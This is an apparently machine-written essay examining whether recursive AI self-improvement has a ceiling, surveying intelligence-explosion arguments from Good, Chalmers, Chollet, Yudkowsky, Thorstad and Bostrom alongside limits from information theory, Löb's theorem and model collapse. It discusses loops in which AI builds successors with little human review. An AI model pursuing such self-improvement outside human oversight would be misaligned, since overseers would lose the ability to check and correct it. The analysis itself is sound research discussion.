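# Is there a ceiling on AI self-improvement? Limits of perception, ambiguous problems and organisation

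## What a ceiling on self-improvement would mean

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The models behind today's chatbots are neural networks, very large collections of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, the network repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to reduce the errors. Later stages reward the network for following instructions or solving practice problems. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, note that these later stages have begun to use as much computing power as the first, and even more. After training, the numbers usually stay fixed.

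In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) use "agent" only for a model that works in a loop, reading the state of its files and tools, acting, taking in the result, and continuing until some condition stops it. Engineers call the software around the model (its instructions, memory, tools and stopping rules) the harness. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) treat an agent as mainly a model and its harness, so changing either one can improve the agent.

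Recursive self-improvement is AI doing work that produces better AI, which then does that work better. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor without help, which it says no system can do yet. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies it to everything from humans doing nearly all the work to humans doing none. The broader definition suits a question about ceilings better, because progress could reach a limit long before humans stop contributing. It also means that the "self" need not be one program. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models an entire research and development system, and in practice what improves is something like a laboratory, with its people, models and chips.

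Any self-improvement process needs an evaluator to determine which of two results is better. The evaluator can be a proof checker, a software test, another model or a person. A closed loop is self-improvement without new data or judgement from outside. Chen and colleagues use "closed" a little more loosely, for loops that run without human review. Even so, they found few examples, and a human still audits the outcome in nearly all the work they surveyed.

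The argument that self-improvement would run away goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in a 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, that an "explosion" will clearly occur once people can put a machine to work designing a better machine. His better-known version, in the 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, starts with a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than humans can, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. As Ord points out, the argument depends on repetition, with each system building a successor that is better at building systems than it was.

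Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow is too strong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that an explosion need not follow if new ideas become harder to find, or if some input the process depends on runs short. Good's imaginary machine is also better at designing machines by definition, whereas a real system can improve at many tasks without getting better at making improvements. Liu and colleagues put this distinction at the centre of their survey. Philosophers and computer scientists have raised broader objections, and the idea that a program could improve itself indefinitely had been labelled the "bootstrap fallacy" by the time of *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007).

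### Stopping, slowing, and speeding up first

A ceiling is a level of capability that further rounds of self-improvement cannot pass. People who predict one often mean something weaker. It is easy to confuse the claims that improvement stops at some level, that it continues but ever more slowly, and that it accelerates for a while and then levels off. An example with invented numbers helps to distinguish them.

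Suppose a system starts with a capability of 1 and its first round of self-improvement adds 10%. If each later gain is half the one before (5%, then 2.5%, and so on), capability approaches a ceiling of about 1.21. If every round adds 10%, there is no ceiling. Capability doubles by the eighth round and reaches about 13,800 after a hundred.

An awkward case lies between these. Suppose the first round adds 10%, and the second, third and fourth add a half, a third and a quarter of that 10%, and so on. These gains also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit. Ord uses the same fact about sums to show how little each round has to contribute for growth to be unbounded. Doubling still takes more than 600 rounds, or half a century at one round a month, and a tenfold gain takes about six billion rounds. This system has no mathematical ceiling, but anyone planning for the next few decades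 could treat it as if it had one.

| Gain in each round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, then half the previous gain each time | 1.18 | 1.21 | 1.21 | levels off at 1.21 |
| 10% every time | 1.33 | 2.59 | about 13,800 | no ceiling |
| 10% divided by the number of the round | 1.19 | 1.33 | 1.67 | no ceiling |
| 10%, 20%, 40%, then half the previous gain each time | 1.85 | 2.68 | 2.69 | levels off at 2.69 |

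After three rounds, the system with a ceiling of 1.21 and the system with shrinking gains but no ceiling differ by about one hundredth, far less than any real test of AI could detect. The system whose gains doubled twice is well ahead of the others and could be mistaken for an explosion, but it levels off at 2.69, and the system that gains 10% every round overtakes it in the eleventh. Ord shows mathematically that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, measurements over a limited stretch can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out.

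There are reasons to expect a burst of progress followed by a plateau. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one part of the work until that part has little room left for improvement. Their example is the low-level code that runs calculations on chips. If that code already works at 50% efficiency, further improvements can at most double its efficiency. Ord sketches a longer sequence for the whole process: steady growth at human speed, then acceleration as AI shortens each round, then steady growth at a much higher speed, and finally a plateau.

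The plateau at the end of that sequence is less controversial than it may sound. In some models of self-improvement, capability goes to infinity at a definite date, but Ord is not sure anyone in the field believes this would literally happen. Most of the disagreement is about how high the plateau is. A ceiling slightly above the best human researchers would be very different from one a million times higher.

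Progress can also appear to level off because of how it is measured. On an exam scored out of 100, a system can never gain more marks than it has left to earn, so its gains must eventually shrink. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) bases a theorem about diminishing returns on this limit. Anthropic reports that within two years, models went from scores in the low single digits to near-perfect scores on SWE-bench, a standard test of fixing real software bugs. After that, the test could record almost no further progress, even if models kept improving. A measure can also exaggerate progress. If a system's error rate falls to zero, the average time between its mistakes goes to infinity, but as Ord observes, the system is only getting every question of that kind right.

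### Three proposed limits

The three limits that follow concern how well the system doing the improving can perceive, handle ambiguous problems, and divide up its work. Governments could also hold back self-improvement, as could shortages of chips, electricity or money, but those limits would come from outside the system.

Perceptual depth is how finely a system distinguishes raw data and how far it can form new concepts from them. A good car mechanic shows fine discrimination by hearing a faint knock in an engine that the owner misses. A very good one forms a new concept by noticing that several odd noises, which everyone had attributed to separate faults, come from a single fault that nobody has named. A mechanic who knows that their own hearing is poor at high pitches will use an instrument instead of guessing.

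The ability to form new concepts matters most for science. Genewein and colleagues discuss an "abstraction barrier", the possibility that systems that learn mainly from human writing may only recombine concepts humans have already formed. They ask what a modern model could do if all its training text predated Newton, and think it very unlikely that it could reason its way to general relativity without calculus or a concept of universal gravitation. Self-knowledge matters for self-improvement too. A weakness in an agent may come from the model, the harness, or their interaction, and Liu and colleagues list the difficulty of telling which among the main obstacles. A system that understands its own workings poorly may keep repairing the wrong part.

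A fuzzy problem is one whose terms, goal or test of success is unclear, or one of a kind the system has not met before. (Fuzzy logic, a branch of mathematics, is something else.) Suppose someone whose parents are visiting asks a new flatmate to make the place look nice. "Nice" is vague, and nobody has mentioned the budget or the cupboard that must stay shut. The flatmate has never met these parents and doesn't know whether they care about dust or flowers. There may be no way to tell afterwards whether it worked, since polite parents would praise the flat anyway.

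AI research contains many fuzzy problems. Anthropic describes how the tasks its staff take on change as they gain experience. They start with tasks like fixing a broken export button, move on to working out how to investigate a network that slows under heavy load, and eventually decide what the team should build next quarter. A test can show that the button works, but no comparable test can show, at the time, that the team chose the right thing to build. Fuzzy problems are therefore hard partly because their solutions are hard to evaluate, and Genewein and colleagues suspect that self-improvement could stall or degenerate if evaluators don't keep up with it.

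Diverse organisation means dividing work among parts or agents that have different knowledge, use different methods and make different mistakes. In a pub quiz with two possible answers to each question, if each player answers 80% correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, a team of three that goes with the majority gets about 90% right, and a team of eleven about 99%. If the players all studied the same subject and make the same mistakes, the team scores 80% whatever its size, although a larger team can still get through more questions in an evening.

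This matters for AI because a laboratory can start a thousand copies of one model in the time it takes to hire one person, but variety may be harder to produce. Genewein and colleagues observe that today's groups of AI agents often gain from working in parallel rather than from real specialisation, and they leave open how much a group of near-identical models can gain from variety in their instructions alone. However, they also raise the possibility that individual systems might plateau near human level because of the abstraction barrier while large groups of them climb well beyond it, so a ceiling on one model would not necessarily be a ceiling on the laboratory that uses it.

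### Four questions to put to any proposed limit

It is fairly easy to show that current systems are bad at something, but we need to answer further questions before that weakness counts as an argument for a ceiling on self-improvement.

1. Does it bind every possible system, or only present designs? A fundamental limit binds any system, whatever its design, data or computing power. Ord lists several kinds of ceiling that differ in just this respect. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and would struggle to predict chaotic events. By contrast, the best possible neural network may fall far short of what some other kind of program could do with the same computing power, and an explosion may stall early because of flaws in the particular system that started it. Some writers use "fundamental" more loosely. Genewein and colleagues include bottlenecks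 that would hold progress at a plateau for a number of years, which is serious but compatible with somebody finding a way round.

2. Does it cap the level, or only the rate? Anything that slows improvement without capping the level it can reach is a friction. Anthropic gives an example from its own offices: Claude now produces code faster than people can review it, so review has become the bottleneck. If AI did nine tenths of the work of development instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the whole would go ten times faster and no more. That is a firm cap on speed, and it puts no cap on where the process ends up. Nor is it much comfort to anyone worried about the speed, since a tenfold acceleration, as Ord remarks, would pack a decade of progress into every year.

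3. Can more data, computing power or better instruments relax it? A blurred image may need only a better camera, and a missing instruction may need only a question to the person who gave it. Other shortages look less responsive. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would let present designs succeed in fields that have no clean way of rating the quality of an answer. If that is right, buying more chips does nothing for the fuzziest problems until someone also finds a better evaluator.

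4. Do human scientists share it, and still make progress? People cannot see X-rays, argue for years over badly posed questions, and work in groups that often think alike. Science advanced anyway, so none of these weaknesses can be enough on its own to stop a research process at or below the level humans have reached. This is a strong reply to many proposed ceilings, but it has two gaps. It leaves open whether the same weakness bites at some higher level. And human scientists had instruments, physical experiments and centuries of correction by a world that did not care about their theories, so the comparison holds only for AI systems that have something similar to work with.

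## Arguments from the nature of intelligence

The oldest arguments for a ceiling start from a claim about what intelligence is, or about how animals, people and early programs behave, and do not depend on measurements of modern AI. In the 2010 paper *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers, who defends the idea of an intelligence explosion, distinguished three ways it could fail. There may be no possible minds much better than ours. Better minds may be possible, but humans may not be clever enough to build one and so start a series of improvements. Or the series may begin, but with each gain smaller than the last. Most sceptics have argued for one of these three possibilities.

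### Programs that ran out of steam

The charge that self-improvement is a "bootstrap fallacy" grew out of decades of disappointment. In Hall's account the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Every program that anyone has built to improve itself has made progress for a while and then stuck at a low level.
2. No animal improves its own intelligence without limit, and neither do people.
3. Therefore no machine will.

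The usual examples for the first premise are AM and EURISKO, two programs by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. AM looked for interesting mathematical concepts by altering and combining the ones it already had, and EURISKO could also alter the rules of thumb that guided its search. Hall finds it ironic that they became the standard examples of failure, since they came closer than anything else to the kind of learning researchers wanted. They ran into trouble because each new concept can combine with all the old ones, so there are soon more possible next steps than the program can sort through. The second premise is partly about perceptual depth. Animals learn a great deal, but Hall sees a clear ceiling on the concepts they can form, and chimpanzees will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI.

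Hall's counterexample is evolution. It also searches, keeps what works and builds on it, so by the same reasoning it should have stalled at single-celled life. Since it didn't, there must be some way to keep a search manageable as its products grow more complex. The argument is limited, because evolution took billions of years and Hall could not say what the technique was. But it does show that the stalling of these programs doesn't imply that every program must stall.

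Hall then asks whether there is a level of capability, which he calls universality, at which a program can improve itself without limit. The idea comes from computing, where any machine above a fairly low threshold can run any program, given enough time and memory. Reaching the human level might not be enough, because people could build a machine as intelligent as themselves, which could build another just as intelligent, and so on forever without any improvement.

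Hall's best evidence for universality is the scientific community. Anything that learns quickly must start with strong assumptions about what it will find, and these sometimes lead to a dead end. A single scientist may be stuck there for life, but a community can try many sets of assumptions until one fits, often because a maverick such as Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift, rejects the field's orthodoxy. Hall concludes that the average person may fall just below universality while science as a whole is above it, and that self-improvement without limit would need a community of AI systems at the level of research scientists. On this view, the community must be diverse to escape the ceiling, and a thousand copies of one system with the same assumptions would not obviously be enough. Hall's confidence that science has no upper bound rests on a few centuries of progress, which is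 also consistent with a bound that science has not yet reached.

### Room above the human level

In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the writer Kevin Kelly argues that minds can't be ranked on a single scale because intelligence is a bundle of many abilities. A squirrel, for example, can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no human could do. Kelly also argues that designers have to trade one ability against another, and that every ability has a finite maximum. He concludes that no mind will beat humans at everything, and asks what evidence we have that the maximum "is not us".

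In the 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, drew a similar conclusion from the "no free lunch" theorem. According to the theorem, no problem-solving method does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems. Chollet inferred that there is no general intelligence, only intelligence for particular problems.

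Eliezer Yudkowsky's answer, in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), is that the average includes universes with no patterns in them, and we don't live in one. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies risks from advanced AI.) Yudkowsky illustrates this with rules for predicting a coin that may be biased. One rule always gives heads a 73% chance, which is perfect for one particular coin and bad for most others. Another, Laplace's rule of succession, learns from the flips. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it estimates the chance of heads as

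(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2).

After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule gives tails a one in six chance. Within a couple of hundred flips, it predicts almost as well as a rule designed for one particular biased coin, even on that coin, and it also does well on every other biased coin. A person is more general still. If the flips keep repeating heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on a one-third chance of heads, while a person soon predicts every flip.

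So in a world with patterns, one method can be more general than another without being the best at everything. This answers Chollet's use of the theorem and, I think, half of Kelly's argument.

Even if a squirrel and an octopus can't be ranked by intelligence, a third mind could still beat both at whatever matters for a given purpose, which for self-improvement is AI research. Trade-offs between abilities are also less of an obstacle than they seem. Kelly points out that machines as a class outdo humans physically although no single machine does, and a laboratory can use the whole class. The remaining question is whether many specialised systems can be organised to work well together.

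Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* lists some likely constraints on the human brain, including the width of the birth canal, the brain's energy needs, the slowness of signals between neurons and the greater share of a larger brain that wiring takes up. These constraints are unrelated to how much a better mind could achieve, so it would be a strange coincidence if they had stopped the brain just where extra intelligence ceases to be useful.

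Sotala also cites a long-running study of exceptionally talented young people. Of those in the top one in 10,000 for ability, 19% later earned patents, compared with 7.5% of those in the top quarter of the top 1% and 1% of the general population. Patents depend on schooling and careers as well as ability, and the figures cover only humans. Still, they show no sign that the benefits of greater ability run out at the top of the human range.

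### Faster thought and better thought

Faster hardware may not get AI past a ceiling if some tasks need abilities that speed does not provide. Hall calculated that ten years after the first human-level AI, hardware progress alone would let the same software run a thousand times faster and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) objects that speed is the wrong measure, because a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess.

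The fast-thinking dog shows that speed is not sufficient by itself, but it leaves open whether speed is enough for a system at the level of a good scientist, which is the case at issue. A human-level researcher who thinks a thousand times faster can already do research, including research into better minds. Yudkowsky guesses that speeding up AI researchers a thousandfold might speed up progress only fiftyfold, because their experiments would still take time.

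Walsh puts more weight on the difference between being good at a task and being able to get better at it. By 2016 neural networks had transformed speech recognition, but people had improved the networks slowly, without any help from better speech recognition. People also find it much easier to learn a new task than to become better learners, and raw scores on intelligence tests have risen only slowly over a century.

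The example of speech recognition is outdated, since a speech recogniser cannot write code and the models that laboratories now use can. The comparison with people is also weaker than it seems, because an AI system's code and training can be changed, while people cannot rewrite their own neurons. But this access helps little unless the system understands itself well enough to find the faulty part.

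Walsh's remaining doubt corresponds to what Chalmers calls a failure to take off. Walsh sees no reason to treat human-level intelligence as a tipping point, though many forecasts do. Even a machine somewhat more intelligent than us might not be able to start runaway self-improvement. Walsh doubts an intelligence explosion, but he still expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years.

### Minds and their surroundings

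Chollet's main argument does not depend on the theorem. Its steps are roughly these:

1. A mind develops only in a particular body, environment and culture. Children who grow up without human company do not acquire language.
2. Most of our problem-solving ability lies outside our brains, in books, tools and institutions.
3. Therefore a better artificial brain would achieve little by itself, and AI will improve only at the pace of the civilisation around it.

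Yudkowsky's best reply for MIRI is that this argument would also rule out humans far outdoing chimpanzees, since chimpanzees depend on their surroundings too. Needing some experience also doesn't mean needing decades of it. AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program, taught itself the board game Go in three days by playing against itself, and surpassed all the knowledge of the game that human players had accumulated. Yudkowsky also doubts that groups of people make good use of their combined brainpower. The chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online.

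The Go example is weaker evidence than Yudkowsky suggests. As Sotala notes, a program can simulate Go perfectly because the rules are complete and determine who has won. No such simulator exists for human society, so a program that practises on its own model of people needs outside data to check whether the model is accurate. Sotala thinks recordings could supply much of this data. Chess players improve by guessing a grandmaster's next move in a published game and then looking it up, and an AI system could do the same with the vast record of human conversation online. This works for anything people have already tried and recorded, but not for experiments nobody has run.

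Writing on The Technium, Kelly calls the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism". He argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, and that cells would still take time to grow. He applies this to AI itself, since inventing better minds takes trial and error as well as thought. His argument supports a limit on the speed of progress rather than a ceiling, and he accepts that AI would speed up discovery considerably.

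Chollet also predicted that a brain with smarter parts would have more trouble coordinating them. If this trouble grew quickly enough, it could cancel the benefit of better parts and so impose an organisational limit. Yudkowsky asks why the same reasoning doesn't show that humans cannot be much smarter than chimpanzees. It's a fair question, though an answer for brains would not establish whether laboratories with thousands of agents face such a limit.

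### Unreliable data, missing feedback and luck

Another group of arguments is based on how hard the world is to learn about. According to the forum essay *Limits of and to (artificial) Intelligence*, rare events leave little evidence, even when they matter most. Causes are hard to establish in any system that contains people, because people form expectations and react to them. More data may not help if it is unreliable or only repeats what the AI already knows. If these difficulties come from the world and not from the mind studying it, then beyond some point greater intelligence will not improve predictions.

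Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but argues that humans are not close to them. The evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament about world events run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. On a scale where a perfect forecaster scores 0 and random guessing scores 0.5, the best participants scored 0.25 at the end of the first year, against 0.37 for the others. A year later they scored 0.07. They were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away. Many spent only a few hours a day on their forecasts, so they can hardly have considered vastly more possibilities than the others did. Forecasting further ahead evidently need not take exponentially more effort, at least over that range. For political events three to five years away, however, accuracy falls towards chance.

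What people can predict also depends on their theories and instruments. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorology developed. Experience now produces real expertise in weather forecasters, as it does in chess masters and test pilots, but not in stockbrokers, parole officers or intelligence analysts. The difference seems to come largely from feedback. A weather forecaster faces the same kind of question every day and soon learns the answer, while an intelligence analyst may face a new kind of question each time and never find out who was right.

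Sotala's evidence on human expertise supports the sceptics' view that fuzzy problems limit improvement. Deciding which line of AI research to pursue is more like intelligence analysis than weather forecasting. If experience doesn't make people much better at such judgements, it is not obvious that it will make machines much better at them. A more capable system might find regularities where humans now find none, as meteorologists did with the weather, but that possibility has to be checked in each field.

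Some of the most important discoveries also depend on luck. Nobody knows to look for them, so a brilliant researcher may have little advantage over blind trial and error. If the distance between such discoveries grows faster than a mind's ability to search, improvement will stall. Human distraction might even help, because it leads people away from the obvious path. But a program can add randomness to its search and make far more attempts than a person could. Recognising a lucky result is harder, since it takes a good evaluator and perhaps a concept the system doesn't yet have. Nobody has measured how far apart the unexpected discoveries are, so the argument remains conditional.

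### Whether the gains keep coming

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and disputes what comes next:

1. An intelligence explosion requires very fast growth to continue while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude.
2. Fast growth usually flattens out, so a claim of this kind needs strong evidence.
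3. The leading defences of the idea do not supply it.
4. Therefore nobody should put much confidence in an explosion.

Extrapolating from fast growth can be misleading, as world population shows. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model predicted it would become infinite by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

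Chalmers's defence rests on the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence is Alan Turing. Chalmers considers Turing's abilities only modestly different from an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer, while the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, so intelligence and design ability are different things.

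The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, offers a formula:

rate of growth in intelligence = design effort / difficulty of improvement.

If AI does the designing, effort rises in step with intelligence, and growth is exponential as long as the difficulty of further improvement stays the same. Bostrom assumes that the difficulty falls as intelligence rises. In the resulting model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. He bases this assumption on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which he treats as the product of roughly constant effort. But Thorstad points out that each doubling took about eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

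Thorstad seems right about that, and the correction removes the main historical support for Bostrom's curve. But under the same formula, as long as effort keeps pace with intelligence, improvement stops at a particular level only if the difficulty becomes infinite there. If difficulty rises in proportion to intelligence, this cancels out the extra effort and intelligence grows at a steady rate. If difficulty rises with the square of intelligence, growth keeps slowing down, but intelligence still passes every level eventually. Thorstad's evidence of rising difficulty is therefore evidence of slower growth. Only his appeal to physical limits points towards a ceiling, and it does not establish how high that ceiling would be.

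Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power brought only steady gains in rating. However, this comparison depends on how intelligence is measured, a problem Walsh raises about any claim that intelligence grows exponentially. In chess, a lead of 400 rating points means odds of about ten to one. If a program gains 400 points every few years, its rating grows linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially because each gain multiplies them by ten.

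Diminishing returns could put a ceiling on self-improvement, but the concept of intelligence doesn't determine how high that ceiling would be. Its height depends on the size of the first gain and how quickly later gains shrink. Walsh writes that a system whose gains halve each time will never get beyond doubling its intelligence. That holds only if the first gain is no more than half the starting level. If the first gain is ten times the starting level, the same halving rule gives a limit of 21 times the starting level.

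## What mathematics and physics rule out

Unlike the philosophical arguments, a theorem can set limits on systems that nobody has built yet, but only on those that meet its assumptions. Several of the results that sceptics cite assume a program that has no contact with the outside world, or one that must never make a mistake, and AI laboratories don't work with programs like that.

### Data that thinking cannot replace

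Suppose an engineer suspects that a metal bar grows slightly longer in a magnetic field, by a tenth of the random scatter between one reading of its length and the next (0.1 standard deviations, in statistical terms). The engineer accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The number of readings needed is about

((1.96 + 0.84) / 0.1)² = 784,

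where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, split between the two directions, and 0.84 from the 80% chance. An instrument with half the scatter doubles the relative size of the effect, and about 196 readings are then enough. With 196 readings from the old instrument, the same test would detect the effect only about 29% of the time, however clever the engineer.

Behind this lies the data processing inequality: processing data cannot add information about the world that the data lack. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, write it as

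*I*(*M*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*M*; *D*, *B*).

Here *M* is the unknown mechanism, *D* the data, *B* any background knowledge and *Y* whatever the system concludes, while *I* is the number of bits of information that one thing carries about another. The only assumption is that the conclusion depends on the mechanism solely through the data and the background knowledge. That is true of every AI system, so none can exceed the limit. But the limit applies to what a system can learn from a given set of data, and a system that can order a better instrument can raise it.

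This limit is also the one that matters less often than it may seem. Zenil and colleagues imagine a long list of zeros with a single 1 somewhere in it. If the list has 1,024 positions, the location of the 1 is 10 bits of information, and the complete list contains all 10. A reader with time to check only half the positions gets 5.5 bits on average. With more time, the reader can get more information from the same list without breaking any law. Similarly, a large number already determines its factors, but finding them can take an enormous amount of computing.

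AI research is partly like factoring, because whether one training method beats another is a fact about programs that a laboratory can discover by running them. In medicine, no amount of computing on old records will reveal how a new molecule acts on patients if the records don't contain the answer. The inequality therefore leaves more room for AI to improve AI than to cure diseases by computation alone, although a model meant to understand the outside world still needs data from it.

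### Can a program write something more complex than itself?

A related limit concerns algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. If a program writes a successor without any input, the successor's complexity can exceed the original program's length by at most a small constant, because the original program produces the successor.

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, reports computer scientist Matt Mahoney's version of this result for repeated self-improvement. After *n* rounds, the system's complexity can have grown only by roughly the logarithm of *n*. This is because anyone can specify the millionth version by giving the first version and the number 1,000,000, which takes about 20 bits. Yampolskiy infers that such a system could gain very little knowledge in practice.

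The bound is correct, but complexity is a poor measure of capability. A very short program could play perfect chess by searching every line of play to the end, but no computer would ever finish running it. A successor of similar length that found a good move in a second would be far more capable with hardly any added complexity. The bound also assumes that the system receives no outside information, while real models take in text, measurements and experimental results.

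Yampolskiy also sketches a proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program cannot solve some problem, then rewrites itself and solves it. The rewriting was part of the solution, so the program could solve the problem all along, which is a contradiction. The proof works only if "cannot solve" means "cannot solve given unlimited time". If it means "cannot solve now", there is no contradiction, just as a student may be unable to solve an equation today but able to solve it after a year's study.

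### Training on one's own output

A language model assigns a probability to every possible text. Suppose a successor trains only on text from its predecessor, and the usual training objective penalises it for giving low probability to that text. Zenil and colleagues show that its expected penalty is

*H*(*Q*) + *D*(*Q* ‖ *R*),

where *Q* is the predecessor's set of probabilities and *R* the successor's. The first term is the unpredictability of the predecessor's text, which the successor cannot change. The second measures how far the two models differ, and it is smallest, at zero, when they are identical. With unlimited samples and perfect training, then, the best possible successor is an exact copy.

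Limited samples make things worse. In a simplified model where each generation copies the output frequencies in *N* samples from the previous one, expected diversity falls by a fraction 1/*N* each round. With 100 samples a round, about 37% of the diversity remains on average after 100 rounds, and eventually only one output is left. Researchers have observed related damage in real models and call it model collapse.

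Surprisingly little outside information can prevent this. Suppose that in each round part of the training target comes from an accurate outside source. If that share is a half, then a third, then a quarter and so on, it shrinks towards zero, yet only 1% of the original error remains after 99 rounds, and the error keeps falling. If the share is a quarter, then a ninth, then a sixteenth, half of the original error remains for ever. What matters is whether the shares add up to an unlimited total. Zenil and colleagues therefore reject the stronger claim that the outside share must stay above some fixed minimum. (With limited samples, the number of samples must also grow fast enough to keep random error down.)

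The outside signal can also come from sources other than human writing. The rules of Go supplied it for AlphaGo Zero. A proof checker can reject an invalid proof regardless of the model's confidence in it, and timing new code can show whether it runs faster. Laboratories routinely use signals like these, so the theorem about exact copies doesn't describe what they do.

It comes closer to describing them on fuzzy problems, where there may be no checker and a model has to judge the work. If models from one family propose a change, set the target and mark the result, a rising score may mean only that they increasingly agree. An intelligence explosion would presumably also need better evaluators, and the more of these the system builds itself, the harder it becomes to tell progress from agreement among models.

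According to the paper's full title, self-improvement is not near without "symbolic model synthesis". The term covers any system that builds and tests explicit programs, equations or causal models, and a neural network can qualify. Zenil and colleagues count two recent AI systems, Fable and Astra, among those that have moved in this direction. Their limit applies to a way of training that laboratories have already stopped relying on alone.

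### Proving that a change is good

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that does the rewriting, but only after proving that the change is beneficial. Löb's theorem implies that no consistent formal system above a modest level of strength can prove that everything it proves is true. A program that reasons in such a system therefore cannot prove that a successor using the same system will approve only good changes.

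*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proves that no procedure can decide, for every possible change, whether that change is an improvement. Rice's theorem similarly shows that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether that program has a given property of behaviour, such as being intelligent.

These results are fundamental, but self-improvement does not require proof that every change is correct. A program can still prove many particular changes correct, such as showing that a faster sorting routine gives the same answers as the old one. Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, and Yampolskiy accepts that a program designed for a known purpose can avoid the problem. Laboratories test a new model on a sample of tasks and accept some risk of error, as scientists do with theories.

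The ceiling is therefore on certainty rather than capability. Without certainty, however, some bugs may remain, and those with no visible effect are hard to find. Yampolskiy worries that they could build up over generations until they damage the system or its judgement of its successors. Careful testing can reduce this risk.

### How well a system must know itself

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could build another as complex as itself. He thought machines below a critical size could make only simpler machines, while those above it could make equally or more complex ones. His solution was a machine that carries its own blueprint, first copying it as text and then following it as instructions. Programmers use the same trick to write a "quine", a program that prints its own code.

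Zhang and colleagues think self-improvement has a similar threshold. They start from a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene, which guarantees that a program can obtain and use its own code. They construct a program that simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the outcome and modifies its code accordingly. Their construction also answers an objection in Yampolskiy's survey, that a system would need all its memory to model itself and have none left for the result. A program can store a compact description of its code and simulate only a short stretch of its behaviour.

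They prove that a program built this way can reach any other program through a finite series of modifications. They also prove that a finite, self-contained program that can deliberately modify every part of itself must contain a working body, a description of that body and something that can turn the description into a running program. They conjecture that self-improvement degrades below this threshold and can continue above it. Even above the threshold, nothing guarantees that the changes will be improvements.

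They interpret the evidence as showing that current models have not crossed it. It has not been established that a model can access its own adjustable numbers, and there are far too many of them to fit into the text it can read at once. An agent can rewrite its harness, but usually not the model inside it.

This is a fair description of a single model, but "self-contained" is a strong assumption. A laboratory has the model's weights on disk, along with the code that trained it, and can run a modified copy, so it already has the body, the description and the means of running it. It lacks a good understanding of *why* the model behaves as it does, but the theorem doesn't require that, since a quine contains its own description without understanding anything. Poor self-knowledge probably makes the search for improvements slower and more wasteful, but these proofs don't show that it sets a ceiling.

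### Unknown problems and the best possible learner

The no-free-lunch theorem, which Chollet used to argue against general intelligence, assumes that an unknown problem is equally likely to be any possible one. Similarly, if a lock has 1,000 settings and there is no clue to the right one, no order of trying them is better than any other. Yampolskiy applies the theorem to a search through all possible minds. He argues that without information to narrow the search, a self-improving program could only try one mind after another.

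AI development doesn't meet the theorem's assumption. Small changes to a neural network usually have small effects on its behaviour, so a partial success helps locate a better one, and training depends on this. The theorem still leaves a difficulty, because every learner, human or machine, needs assumptions about what it will find, and assumptions that worked on familiar problems may be wrong for a new kind. Greater intelligence doesn't guarantee that they will be right, and the learner can find out only through feedback from the new problem.

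One way to choose assumptions is to prefer simple explanations, and this leads to the best-understood upper limit on intelligence. Genewein and colleagues describe the theory of Universal AI, built around an ideal agent called AIXI:

1. It considers every world that a computer program could simulate, and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. One extra bit of length roughly halves the weight.
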